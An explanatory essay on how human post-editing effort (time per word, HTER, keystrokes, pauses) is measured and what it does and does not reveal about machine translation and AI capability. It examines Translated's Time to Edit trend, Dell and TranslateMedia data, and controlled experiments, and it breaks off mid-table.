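# What human correction effort reveals and hides as a measure of AI capability

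## What correction effort is and how it is measured

Post-editing is the correction of a machine-made draft until it meets a required standard. The term comes from translation, where a person, usually a professional translator, checks a machine translation against the original and corrects it. *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* (Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of the language industry that ranked post-editing second among the tasks most in demand. People correct AI drafts of program code, medical notes and office documents in much the same way.

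Correction effort is the time, editing actions and mental work that a person spends on checking and fixing AI output. It is an appealing measure of AI capability because if people need less effort to bring a system's drafts up to the same standard, the drafts have presumably improved. The translation company Translated has tracked its translators' correction time for years, under the name Time to Edit (TTE), and interprets the decline as progress toward general AI.

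The first evaluations of machine translation simply asked people how good the output was, but people disagree. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) called human judgments "expensive and noisy" in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver explain that evaluators can agree poorly with one another, and even with their own earlier scores, because they tire, know too little, or interpret the same vague guidelines differently.

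Automatic scores are consistent but capture only part of translation quality. BLEU, the most common, counts how many sequences of one to four words in the machine's output also occur in one or more human reference translations, and penalizes output shorter than the reference. It is quick and cheap to run, but it gives a poor score to a correct translation whose wording differs from the references.

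Time is an attractive measure of correction effort because it costs money. Agencies use it to set translators' rates and plan delivery dates. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, quotes the translation researcher Hans P. Krings, who called time "the most visible and economically most important aspect of post-editing effort".

### Three kinds of effort

Krings ran his experiments in 1989 and 1990, and his book on them, *Repairing Texts*, came out in English in 2001. He distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice an error and decide how to fix it. Nunes Vieira (2015) explains in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation* that Krings considered cognitive effort central because it influences both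 how many edits a person makes and how long the job takes. On this account, the total time is made up of thinking and editing. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie object in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* that the two can't simply be added, because people think while they type, so post-editing time can't be divided cleanly between them.

Measuring temporal effort requires only a clock. Translation software shows a text in segments, usually sentences, and can time each one separately. The recorded time can include interruptions, such as a telephone call. PosEdiOn, the recording program that Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver used, therefore has a pause button and logs when the translator switches to another application, which may be a dictionary or something unrelated to the task.

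There are two ways to measure technical effort. A keystroke log records what the person did, while edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn the draft into the corrected text. Lacruz and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who starts to change a sentence, then decides against it and restores the original. The edit distance is zero, although the person has both typed and thought. Keystroke logs can also be incomplete, since some programs record the keyboard but not the mouse.

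No instrument measures cognitive effort directly, so researchers have inferred it from people's own ratings, what they say while thinking aloud, the length of their pauses and their eye movements.

### The formulas

Time per word is the simplest:

> time per word = seconds spent on the segment ÷ number of words in the segment

TTE divides correction time by a number of words, but researchers differ on which words to count. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, divided the time by the length of the corrected sentence. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, used the length of the machine's draft. If a translator takes 60 seconds to trim a draft from 20 words to 16, the first method gives 3.75 seconds per word and the second gives 3.

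Edit distance takes a little more work. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the draft into the first j words of the corrected version. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and producing j words from nothing takes j insertions. Every other value follows from smaller ones:

> D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

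The three options are to delete a word, insert one, or pair the two current words, where c is 0 if they match and 1 if one has to replace the other. A computer fills in the table, and the value for the two complete sentences is the edit distance. The same procedure works on characters instead of words. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text gives a share instead of a count.

HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, adds one more kind of edit. Moving a block of neighbouring words to another place, whatever the size of the block and however far it goes, counts as a single shift:

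> HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected version

When shifts are allowed, finding the true minimum takes too much computation, so the software first chooses the most helpful shifts one at a time and then applies the procedure above to what remains.

Comparing a machine translation with an independent human one can penalize differences in wording that don't change the meaning, a problem that BLEU shares. The "human-targeted" part addresses this. In an example from Snover and colleagues, turning a machine's sentence into a 13-word human translation took four edits, or 31 per hundred words, although the only difference in meaning was that the machine's sentence lacked the word "American". To avoid this, they had a person edit the machine's own output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then counted the edits between the output and that version.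 For 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, this lowered the average from 49.6 to 33.5 edits per hundred words.

Snover and colleagues coached the people who did that editing to make as few changes as possible, and report that uncoached editors would produce much higher scores. Working translators don't have such instructions, so an HTER taken from their everyday work includes changes made for taste as well as necessary repairs. The denominator also varies between papers. The original version used the average length of the independent translations, so that "crafty annotators" could not lower their scores by writing long sentences. Koponen's dissertation uses the corrected version's length, as in the formula above, and Lacruz and colleagues describe the denominator as the length of the machine's output.

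### One sentence, two drafts

Suppose a German news item gives the size of an investment fund as "1,6 Billionen Euro". A German Billion is a trillion in English, so the correct translation is "The fund manages 1.6 trillion euros." One system produces "The fund manages 1.6 billion euros" and another produces "The funds manages 1.6 trillions euro."

The draft with "billion" reads well, and the translator notices the mismatch only by checking it against the German. Even then, the journalist may have copied the figure from an English source without converting it, which would make the machine's version right by accident. The translator therefore looks up the fund's size before changing one word. The other draft has three wrong endings, all visible at first glance, and a figure that nobody has reason to doubt. The times below are invented for illustration, but the edit counts are exact, excluding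 punctuation.

| Measure | Draft with "billion" | Draft with three wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 | 3 |
| HTER | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| Characters changed | 2 | 3 |
| Keystrokes, with the mouse used to place the cursor | 3 | 3 |
| Time | 42 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Time per word | 7.0 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The "billion" draft is three times better than the other draft by HTER, almost five times worse by time, and equal by keystrokes. For comparison, the five professionals in the study by Scarton and colleagues averaged between 2.4 and 4.2 seconds per word on the same 1,047 segments.

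Across those segments, the other measures correlated with time per word, but not tightly, so edits are a fair guide to time over a thousand sentences but a poor one for any particular sentence. Scarton and colleagues computed rank correlations between time per word and each of the other measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With all five translators averaged, the correlation was 0.76 for keystrokes per character, 0.69 for HTER, 0.52 for crowd workers' ratings of how well the meaning came across, and 0.33 for BLEU.

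### Why cognitive effort can only be inferred

Nunes Vieira defines cognitive effort as the amount of mental resources a person allocates to a task. That amount can't be read from screen or keyboard activity, and very little of the work is typing. Krings had his subjects think aloud and sorted what they did into categories. Physical writing made up 15 percent of the processes he counted, while mentally composing the new text made up 44 percent. These are shares of the processes, not of the time. Thinking aloud also slows people down, may change how they think, and captures only what they are conscious of.

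Pauses in typing look more objective. Lacruz and colleagues count the pauses of at least 300 milliseconds and divide by the number of words. A threshold below about 200 milliseconds would pick up the ordinary gaps between letters. The choice of statistic also matters. An earlier researcher measured the share of total time that people spent pausing and found no link with the text features she expected to cause difficulty. Lacruz and colleagues attribute this to hard edits producing clusters of short pauses, which add little to the total. Counting pauses has the opposite weakness, because the long stop over "billion" would count as only one. Neither measure can show why someone paused. Koponen's dissertation lists planning, looking something up, rereading what they had just written, and reading on as possible reasons.

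Eye trackers use reflected infrared light to detect where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers record how often and for how long the gaze rests, assuming that more and longer rests mean harder thinking. This assumption has some support. Nunes Vieira found that eye movements, people's own ratings and think-aloud records correlated with one another, which suggests that they have something in common.

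Even a perfect measure of mental effort would partly reflect the person doing the editing. Lacruz and colleagues distinguish the cognitive demand a text places on its editor from the effort the editor exerts. A conscientious translator may work hard on a draft that a careless one accepts with little checking.

The case for using time to measure cognitive effort begins with the failures of edit counts. Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, studied English news sentences translated into Spanish, which three professional translators had scored for how much editing they needed. She selected 37 sentences that the translators had judged to need changes to about half the sentence or more, but whose actual edits came to a third of the length or less. These sentences were about twice as long as equally lightly edited ones with good scores,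 and more of their words had changed position. She suggests that length makes it hard to see what needs fixing. Long sentences may also have scored worse just because they looked daunting, since the scores record the translators' impressions of the work.

Koponen and colleagues then studied editing time directly. Eight editors corrected 1,484 English-to-Spanish machine translations from eight systems. For each editor, the researchers took the four sentences that combined the longest time per word with the fewest edits, and matched them with sentences of similar length and HTER that had been corrected quickly. They then classified every error the editors had fixed in the 32 slow sentences and 32 fast ones. Right words in the wrong form made up 18 percent of the errors in the fast group and 10 percent in the slow group. Wrong words that were also the wrong part of speech, such as a noun where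 the sentence needed a verb, made up 5 percent in the fast group and 9 percent in the slow group. Mistranslated idioms and misplaced phrases were also more common in the slow sentences.

So time captures something about the difficulty of an error that an edit count leaves out, but the differences are modest and come from only 64 sentences. The ranking of errors from easy to hard was also partly a guess, and superfluous words, which it rated as harder to fix than wrong words, appeared more often in the fast group.

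The same study shows how much the measurements depend on the editor. All eight editors corrected the same 20 translations, and they varied more in how long they took than in how much they changed. The third-slowest editor had the second-lowest HTER and used fewer keystrokes than the two fastest. That editor seems to have planned the changes before typing them once, while others typed, deleted and retyped.

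### From seconds to general capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property it is said to measure. A bathroom scale has high construct validity for weight but not for health. Treating falling correction time as a sign of progress toward general AI requires four successive inferences, each of which can fail even if the others hold.

Time per word is a reliable measure of effort only if it changes with the work a draft requires, and not with the translator, the length of breaks or the method of discarding outliers. In the data of Scarton and colleagues, one professional's times predicted the average times of the other four with rank correlations of only about 0.6. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver recorded all three kinds of effort (time, keystrokes and pauses) while 18 translation students corrected two halves of a news article, translated either by the commercial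 system DeepL or by a system the researchers had trained. On one half, DeepL's version took 21 percent longer per word to correct, although it needed about half the keystrokes and half the pauses. Over both halves together, its total time was slightly higher. After the researchers removed segments with extreme values, DeepL's output was 15 percent faster to correct per word. They suspect that unrecorded breaks had distorted the measured times.

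Correction effort doesn't always reflect output quality. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review that should say "Do not buy this product" but comes out as "Do buy this product". A post-editor needs to add only one word, but a reader without the original would get the opposite advice. They also describe a clumsy sentence about battery life that anyone can understand but that takes at least five edits to correct. Nor does effort rise steadily as quality falls. Krings found that middling sentences took more effort to correct than bad ones, apparently because people kept going back to compare them with the original, whereas they could discard a hopeless draft and write their own. Correction effort also leaves out any errors that nobody notices.

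A fall in average correction effort is evidence that a system has become more skilled only if the mix of texts has stayed comparable. The system's drafts may improve because it translates better, or because the documents became simpler or closer to ones it had already learned from. Koponen's dissertation collects evidence that features of the source text independently affect correction time. For example, very long and very short sentences both tend to take longer to correct than the number of edits would predict.

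The last inference is from skill at the task to general capability, meaning ability across many different kinds of task. Measuring correction time more accurately doesn't help here, because even a perfect record of how long translators take to correct translations would only cover translation. We would need evidence from programming, medicine or scientific research to know whether progress in those fields goes along with progress in translation.

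## What records of professional translation work show

Translation companies have records of how long translators spend correcting drafts on ordinary jobs for paying clients. These records are far larger than any experiment. Scarton and colleagues timed five professionals on 1,047 segments, whereas the company Translated has timed more than 2 billion segments. But nobody controlled which translator corrected which text, or which system drafted it, so a change in the average time can have several causes.

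### Translated's series

Translated, a company in Rome, made TTE its standard measure in 2011, and its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the results at a machine translation conference in 2022. The accompanying announcement, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, describes more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, or about 15,000 each. They post-edited in Matecat, a translation program that began as an EU-funded research project. For TTE, the company counts the words in the source text, not in the draft or the corrected version.

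A ranking program called T-Rank picks the translator for each job from more than 500,000 freelancers, using over 30 factors that include subject expertise, past quality and punctuality. The 136,000 translators are therefore not a cross-section of the profession. The texts they worked on range from literature to technical material and transcribed speech.

Three machine translation systems supplied the drafts. In 2015 and 2016, Google's statistical system produced them by combining phrases it had counted in existing translations. Google's neural system followed. In 2018 the translation company introduced ModernMT, a neural system that adapts to translators' corrections as they work, and almost all the translators soon chose it.

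The company published the trend as a graph, and the figures here come from press reports. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gives about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds at the time of the article, a fall of 43 percent. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 when the data came out. Both pairs of figures imply a fall of roughly 0.2 seconds a year, about double the "little more than one-tenth of a second" that MultiLingual states. The points lie close to a straight line, which the company extends to one second per word, the time it says a translator needs to check a flawless translation.

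Translated doesn't appear to have published a TTE value since 2022, though it still uses the measure. Its customer guide, *Human-AI Collaboration Metrics*, calls TTE the company's "primary anchor metric" but contains no figures. The guide defines TTE as the average time per segment, which would make the number depend on sentence length. The company's reports on Lara, the translation model it launched in November 2024, mostly use other measures. *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* still defines the goal by how long top translators spend reviewing, but the progress chart in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* counts errors per thousand words. *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) reports how often three linguists preferred the new version to the old one.

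In *Translator aims for singularity*, Sold quotes Trombetti at Lara's launch promising one second per word for the following year, but gives no current figure alongside the quote. In March 2026 the news site OKdiario still put the time "closer to 2 seconds", which is probably the 2022 figure repeated. So the public series ends before the company moved to large language models, the technology behind Lara.

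### Why the company prefers time to automatic scores

Translated mainly argues that edit distance and BLEU miss the thinking that a tiny correction can require, as in the "billion" example. The company adds that using correction time leaves the judgment to professional translators, who check the translations anyway.

Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* adds criticisms of automatic scores, including COMET, a newer alternative to BLEU. The scores usually come from test sets of about 500 sentences, they can vary with the test set, and people can game them. A score from one day also reveals little about an engine that keeps learning from corrections, as ModernMT does.

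These are fair points, but the company also says that TTE averaged over many segments is an accurate estimate with low variance. The variance is low because chance differences between sentences nearly cancel out over 2 billion timings. Averaging doesn't remove a steady drift, though. If the texts became 2 percent easier each year, the average would fall by about 2 percent each year, however many sentences were timed.

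Translated itself says that content type, the translator's competence and the deadline strongly influence any quality measurement in production, and it criticizes automatic scores for not accounting for them. Measuring seconds per word doesn't account for them either. A fixed test set has faults, but it keeps the texts the same from year to year.

### What the filters do to the trend

The company averaged only part of what it had collected. It kept sentences from high-quality completed jobs in six languages that had no match in the translation memory, a store of earlier translations that the software searches for sentences similar to the current one. It then removed sentences that nobody had edited, sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, jobs for large customers, and conversions between variants of one language, such as British and American English. The 2 billion is the number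 collected before this filtering, and the announcement has no count of what remained.

Removing unedited sentences matters most. The company says these sentences "don't provide information about TTE", which is a strange reason because the measure's target is a draft that needs no correction. An invented example shows how the filter can affect the measure. Translators receive 100 sentences of equal length in each of two years, and they need 1 second per word to read a sentence and leave it unchanged.

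| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched sentences | 20, at 1.0 second per word | 60, at 1.0 second per word | |
| Edited sentences | 80, at 3.5 seconds per word | 40, at 3.0 seconds per word | |
| Average of edited sentences | 3.5 | 3.0 | −14% |
| Average of all sentences | (20 × 1.0 + 80 × 3.5) ÷ 100 = 3.0 | (60 × 1.0 + 40 × 3.0) ÷ 100 = 1.8 | −40% |

The full average fell by 1.2 seconds. It would have fallen by 1.0 second even if edited sentences had still taken 3.5 seconds in year 2, because more drafts were good enough to leave alone. The filtered average doesn't reflect that 1.0-second drop.

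The filtered average can rise even as the output improves, because the easiest edits tend to disappear first and the segments that still need editing are harder. *98*, an article by Phrase, a rival maker of translation software, gives the example of a job with five segments, three of which need edits that take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. When an improvement makes the 6-second edit unnecessary, the average for edited segments rises from 8 seconds to 9, while the average for all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6. Phrase therefore keeps the untouched segments in its own statistics.

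On this point, Translated's published decline is probably too small. It would be too large if translators had begun making quick, optional changes to sentences they would once have left alone, because those edits would add short times to the edited group.

An average that includes untouched sentences may count some that nobody read. Kirchner (2020), in *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale*, examined a year of English-to-German translation at Dell. Translators had left 1,890 machine-translated segments unchanged, or 12 percent of the total. The software recorded no time at all for 1,389 of these, which suggests that the translators had approved them unseen. They had opened the other 501, which averaged 7 words and took an average of 8 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds per word. Counting the unopened segments as zero seconds would make the machine translation look better merely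 because translators had not checked it. The cleanest solution would be to publish the average both with and without untouched sentences, along with the share of sentences untouched and the share never opened.

#### The 10-second limit

Some time limit is necessary, since a sentence left open over lunch would otherwise count as very hard, but where to set it is a matter of judgment. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti (2012), in *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, kept only segments that took between 0.5 and 30 seconds per word. Trombetti later presented the TTE series, which had an upper limit of 10 seconds per word. Phrase drops any segment that takes more than 30 seconds in total, regardless of its length in words.

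A time limit that excludes slow sentences can hide real progress. Suppose 10 of every 100 sentences take 12 seconds per word in year 1 and only 5 do in year 2, while the rest take 3 seconds per word in both years. The average for all sentences falls from 3.9 to 3.45 seconds per word, or 12 percent. Without the slow sentences, the average is 3 in both years.

The limit can also hide errors becoming harder to correct. The "billion" draft took 42 seconds for six words, or 7 seconds per word, and would stay in the sample. If the translator had needed another 20 seconds to find the fund's size, the sentence would have been excluded. If newer systems make fewer obvious mistakes but leave more errors that take research to correct, the limit excludes the sentences that would show this and exaggerates the improvement. The share of sentences above the limit in each year would help show which effect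 is larger, but Translated hasn't published it.

Dell's records show how much excluding slow segments can change a comparison. In English-to-German work, correcting a machine-drafted segment took 44 seconds on average, 76 percent longer than the 25 seconds for adapting a stored translation that was 75 to 84 percent similar. When Kirchner counted only segments that took up to 60 seconds, which left 81 percent of the machine-drafted ones, the difference shrank to 25 percent.

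#### Languages, customers and stored translations

The six languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Translated chose them because they have plenty of data and "proven MT efficiency". That makes the level of TTE look better than it would across all languages. The choice may also exaggerate the trend, if machine translation had proved itself in these languages by improving quickly. But it may understate the trend if languages that started from a worse position improved even faster. Trombetti told TNW that the forecast was limited to the top 10 languages and texts of average complexity, and that a perfect translation may never come for some rare languages.

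Large customers have engines and translation memories tuned to their own texts, and the company says their editing times are "far better than average". Excluding these customers raises the average editing time in every year. If their engines also improved faster, which seems likely but isn't documented, the published decline is too small. But the exclusion also prevents the average from falling just because the company won more big customers.

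As a translation memory grows, it covers more of the routine sentences, so the sentences with no match are increasingly unusual ones. That would push correction time up and hide some progress. The requirement of high delivered quality probably removes rushed jobs. Removing them makes the decline in correction time look smaller if rushing was more common in the later years, and larger if it was more common earlier.

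#### Translators who choose the engine

Translators could choose their engine, and Translated reports that they used machine translation only when it was useful. Drafts that translators rejected at once may therefore be missing from the data. There were presumably more of these in 2015 than in 2022, so the early averages make machine translation look better than it was, and the measured decline in correction effort is again too small.

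But average TTE would also fall, without any change in the drafts, if the people who were good at post-editing did more of it each year. T-Rank could add to this effect, because a ranking that gets better at finding fast and accurate translators lowers TTE by itself. The newer customer guide describes using performance data in T-Rank to find the people who work most efficiently with particular models, but it is unclear whether the company did this during the published years.

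The company had expected TTE to drop whenever a major new engine arrived, and was surprised by how smoothly it fell. It attributes this to translators switching engines at different times, which spread out each improvement. That is plausible, but the decline would also look smooth if part of it came from something gradual, such as growing experience or small improvements to the software. Separate averages for each engine in the same year would help distinguish these explanations, although the translators who switched early may have differed from the rest.

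### The company's reply on tools and quality

Translated acknowledges that, besides draft quality, changes in Matecat and in the quality translators deliver affect TTE, but it considers both effects negligible over the long run. It says that the tool's effect is of a smaller order of magnitude than a typical TTE, and that the time translators spend on perfect drafts has stayed stable. Delivered quality has not changed significantly either, judging by the company's own error counts.

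The effect should be compared with the decline of about 1.5 seconds, since that is what needs explaining, and not with a typical TTE. An effect one tenth the size of a typical TTE would be 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, which is 13 to 23 percent of that decline.

The stable time for perfect drafts is better evidence. It should have fallen if Matecat had made it quicker to open, read and confirm a sentence. But it doesn't show whether correcting became quicker, because a translator who changes nothing doesn't need a term search or a replace command. Dell's records contain 219 lightly edited segments with no editing time, and Kirchner found that search-and-replace operations have this effect. A translator who starts using search-and-replace more often will therefore appear to be correcting better drafts.

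Evidence on how much the software affects correction time is mixed. Federico and colleagues estimated that window layout and shortcuts can change the time by half a second per segment. On a 15-word sentence that is 0.03 seconds per word, which supports the company. Vela, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow*, found a far larger difference. Sixteen translation students corrected the same ten sentences, with eight students using Matecat and eight using a program with a busier screen. The Matecat group took 1,360 seconds on average and the other group 3,468. The groups were small, the students had no professional experience, and two rival programs may differ much more than two versions of Matecat, so the result shows only that the choice of tool can greatly affect correction time.

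The reply also leaves out the other influences, including the ones Translated names when it criticizes automatic scores. In its longer article, the company describes the progress as "highly dependent on the operational efficiency of the overall translation production infrastructure", which means that some of the fall in TTE reflects how the company organizes its work.

### A second series, from Dell

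The time translators spent per word also fell at Dell, which used different software and a different engine, so Translated's trend is less likely to be an accident of its own methods. Dell's translators worked in a program called GlobalLink and corrected drafts from Microsoft's engine. Between January 2018 and November 2019, the trendline for the nine main languages rose from 1,050 to 1,300 words an hour, which cut the time per word by 19 percent, from 3.4 seconds to 2.8. The amount of editing also fell, from 25 characters per hundred to 20. During that period Dell moved from a customized statistical system to a generic neural one and then to customized neural ones.

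Dell's trend was much less smooth than Translated's. Productivity rose and fell from month to month, and Kirchner suggests that several factors besides draft quality were driving it. In one category of Korean texts, editing fell by 48 percent, but productivity dropped by 7 percent when it should have risen. Translators also worked faster on texts that only had to be "good enough" than on those that required high quality. Kirchner suggests that the reasons include simpler language, lower expectations and job size, since people pick up speed in a long document. A company that received more product manuals and fewer marketing texts would see its average correction time fall even if it never changed its translation engine.

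The clock at Dell ran only while a segment was open, so time spent on research elsewhere often went unrecorded. This makes the measured speeds too high, but it affects the trend only if the amount of outside research changed over time.

### Ninety million words at TranslateMedia

Neither company's series includes a comparison with people translating from scratch. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) makes that comparison using records from TranslateMedia, a translation company. The data cover 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs, from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. Linguists translated about 66 million of the words from scratch and produced the other 24 million by post-editing drafts from an adaptive neural engine. Both services aimed for the same publishable quality, and a second linguist revised every text. Most of the texts were marketing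 material.

Post-editing was on average 66 percent faster than human translation in words per hour, which corresponds to about 40 percent less time if every job ran at the average speed. The difference varied by language, from 130 percent faster for English-to-French to 7 percent slower for English-to-Swedish. The Swedish figure is based on over a million post-edited words.

#### The Polish reversal

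For English to Polish, the average over all jobs made post-editing 18 percent faster. Terribile then removed outliers with a standard rule based on quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the jobs:

> upper limit = third quartile + 1.5 × (third quartile − first quartile)

The lower limit lies the same distance below the first quartile. The middle half of the Polish post-editing jobs ran from about 290 to 860 words an hour, which puts the upper limit near 1,715. The 11 percent of jobs above that limit averaged 2,522 words an hour. Without them, post-editing averaged 520 words an hour and was now 4 percent slower than human translation, which averaged 544 with its own outliers removed.

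The fastest job was almost certainly not done at its recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour. Terribile calculated that a person reading both the source and the translation at the top of the normal range could cover at most 9,900 words an hour, and this post-editor had also changed a fifth of the text. The speeds of two other jobs she examined, 2,378 and 1,709 words an hour, were possible, but she found nothing in the files to show whether they were accurate.

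The rule biases the result because its lower speed limit for these jobs is below zero, so it removes only fast jobs. If we convert the speeds to time per word, as TTE does, the same rule removes only slow jobs, those below roughly 145 words an hour. Because the reversal depends partly on the choice of unit, it is weak evidence that post-editing slowed Polish translators down, but stronger evidence that a minority of very fast jobs produced the whole 18 percent gain.

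Terribile's conclusion that post-editing "decreased speed in 89% of tasks" is also too strong, because the calculation concerns the average of those tasks. Many of them may have been faster with a draft than without one.

#### Differences between translators

The linguists varied at least as much as the languages. In Terribile's data, the linguist at the 75th percentile for average post-editing speed was 616 words an hour faster than the one at the 25th. The corresponding gap in time was 1.27 hours per thousand words, or 4.6 seconds per word, which is three times the decline that Translated reported over seven years. The comparison is rough because the two companies time the work differently, but it suggests that a fairly small change in who does the correcting could noticeably shift a company's average.

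The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Linguists differed more in post-editing than in human translation when measured in words per hour, but less when measured in hours per thousand words. This is because going from 1,000 to 2,000 words an hour saves half an hour per thousand words, while going from 250 to 500 saves two hours. Averages also depend on the unit. If one thousand-word job runs at 500 words an hour and another at 2,000, the average of the two speeds is 1,250, but the jobs together take 2.5 hours, or 800 words an hour.

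Some of the variation comes from different ideas of what a finished text looks like. In the field test by Federico and colleagues, 12 professionals worked with and without machine suggestions, and those in the same subject area received the same documents. Their time savings ranged from 4 to 52 percent. Some accepted any draft that had the right meaning, while others also improved the style. The slower translators gained most. Terribile also reports, in a summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, that the same person's speed varied widely between texts.

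#### Edits and speed

Terribile measured how closely speed followed edit distance with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of jobs and asks whether the job with more edits was the faster or the slower one. Ignoring ties:

> tau = (pairs in which more edits went with higher speed − pairs in which more edits went with lower speed) ÷ all pairs

A tau of −1 would mean that more edits always went with slower work, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. For edits to the machine's output, tau was −0.367, which means the more heavily edited job was slower in about 68 percent of pairs of jobs and faster in the rest. When she included edits to stored translations and repeated sentences, tau weakened to −0.191, or about 60 percent of pairs. Part of that drop may come from exact matches, which the software locked against editing.

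For edits to the machine's output, the link was weakest in English to Swedish, at −0.268, and strongest in English to Italian, at −0.440. Dell's records show a similar mismatch between edits and time. Machine drafts from English into French needed 19 percent fewer edits than similar stored translations but took 9 percent longer to correct, even with the slowest segments excluded. These results support Translated's decision to measure time instead of edits. They don't show that time measures the machine alone, because much of the difference between time and edits comes from the translator and the text.

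### Why random assignment matters

At TranslateMedia, managers and clients chose which jobs went to post-editing, based partly on how well the engine handled the language and subject. The texts they chose were typically well structured and often repetitive. The translators also differed. Of the 879 linguists, 665 did only human translation, 17 did only post-editing and 197 did both. The 66 percent therefore reflects easier texts and a different set of translators as well as the machine's help.

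Differences in the texts alone can make post-editing look much faster than human translation. Suppose that everyone translates easy texts at 1,000 words an hour and hard ones at 500, and that a machine draft makes no difference to speed. If 80 percent of the post-editing jobs are easy but only 20 percent of the human translation jobs are, post-editing averages 900 words an hour and human translation 600. Post-editing would then appear 50 percent faster in the records.

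Terribile found that revisers, who check the first linguist's work, were 38 percent faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the company asked for the same standard and paid the same for both. Terribile suggests that the texts may have been easier, that the post-edited versions may have been better, or that revisers may have taken less care because they looked down on post-editing. The time saved is harmless in the first two cases but comes at the expense of quality in the third, and we can't tell from the times alone which explanation is right.

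Random assignment would separate these causes. If a company randomly assigned both texts and translators to human translation or post-editing, the two groups would have similar shares of easy texts and fast translators. For a trend like Translated's, the company could keep an old engine running and use it to draft a small random share of the sentences, without telling the translators which ones. Within any month, the same people would be correcting both engines' drafts in the same version of Matecat, on the same kinds of text, so a difference in correction time would come from the engines. The rest of the change from year to year would come from other causes.

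In a 2012 study, Federico and colleagues had the same translators work with and without machine suggestions. They took 27 percent less time on average with suggestions. But everyone translated the half without suggestions first, so they had already had a chance to get used to the subject before they saw any.

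## Experiments that compare better and worse systems

To find out whether correction time falls when only the system improves, an experimenter has to change the drafts while keeping the editors and the texts the same. This is difficult because editors remember sentences they have already corrected. Experimenters usually solve this with a crossed design, in which every editor works with every system and every text appears with every system, but no editor sees the same text twice.

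In an invented example, Ana takes 3 seconds per word to correct the old system's draft of text A, and Ben takes 5. Text B takes each of them 1 second per word longer, and the new system saves 1 second per word on either text. If Ana corrects all the new system's drafts and Ben corrects all the old system's drafts, she averages 2.5 seconds per word and he averages 5.5, so the new system appears to save 3 seconds. In a crossed design, Ana corrects text A from the old system and text B from the new one, and Ben corrects text A from the new system and text B from the old one. The old system's average is then (3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4.5 and the new system's is (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which gives the true saving of 1 second.

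### Nine systems built to differ

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, used this design with nine English-to-Spanish statistical systems. They made each system worse than the last by halving the training data, from 14.7 million sentences down to 57,000, which lowered the BLEU score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 30.4 to 24.9. Nine professional translators each corrected four news texts of about 650 words, with roughly equal amounts from each system.

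The best system's drafts took 4.06 seconds per word to correct, and the worst system's took 5.03. In a linear fit to the nine systems' averages, correction time fell by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3 to 4 percent, for each extra BLEU point (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.21). This is good evidence that correction time depends on the system, since the nine systems differed only in how much text they were trained on.

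The line accounts for 83 percent of the variation between the nine averages. It would do much worse on single sentences, because averaging over about 130 sentences per system removed most of the differences between sentences. Even among the averages, the second-best system took longer than the third, fifth and sixth. The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely, since the line would reach zero seconds at a BLEU score of about 55.

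Speed varied far more between translators than between systems. The fastest translator averaged 2.86 seconds per word and the slowest 6.36, a gap of 3.5 seconds, compared with about 1 second between the best and worst systems.

Correction time also doesn't reflect the full benefit of better drafts, because people spent longer on the worst system's drafts and still produced worse translations. After correction, 32 of that system's 135 sentences fell below the researchers' quality threshold, compared with 15 of 132 for the best system. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on time, though, because the only statistically significant difference was between the worst system and the sixth-best, which had 10 sentences below the threshold.

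### Thirteen neural systems

Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, repeated the comparison with 13 neural systems translating from English to Czech. They used 99 segments from eight documents, which included news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Eleven of the systems were the researchers' own, and the other two came from Google and Microsoft. Ten of the researchers' systems were the same model saved at different points in training. They also included a version with no translation and one with an existing human translation.

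Fifteen professional post-editors each worked through all eight documents, with a different source for each document's draft. Seventeen reviewers then revised the results.

Output from better systems needed fewer changes. The researchers measured the changes with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in two texts and equals 1 when the texts are identical. However, correction time did not correspond to BLEU scores, as the selected results show.

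| Draft | BLEU | Similarity of draft to corrected text | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.52 |
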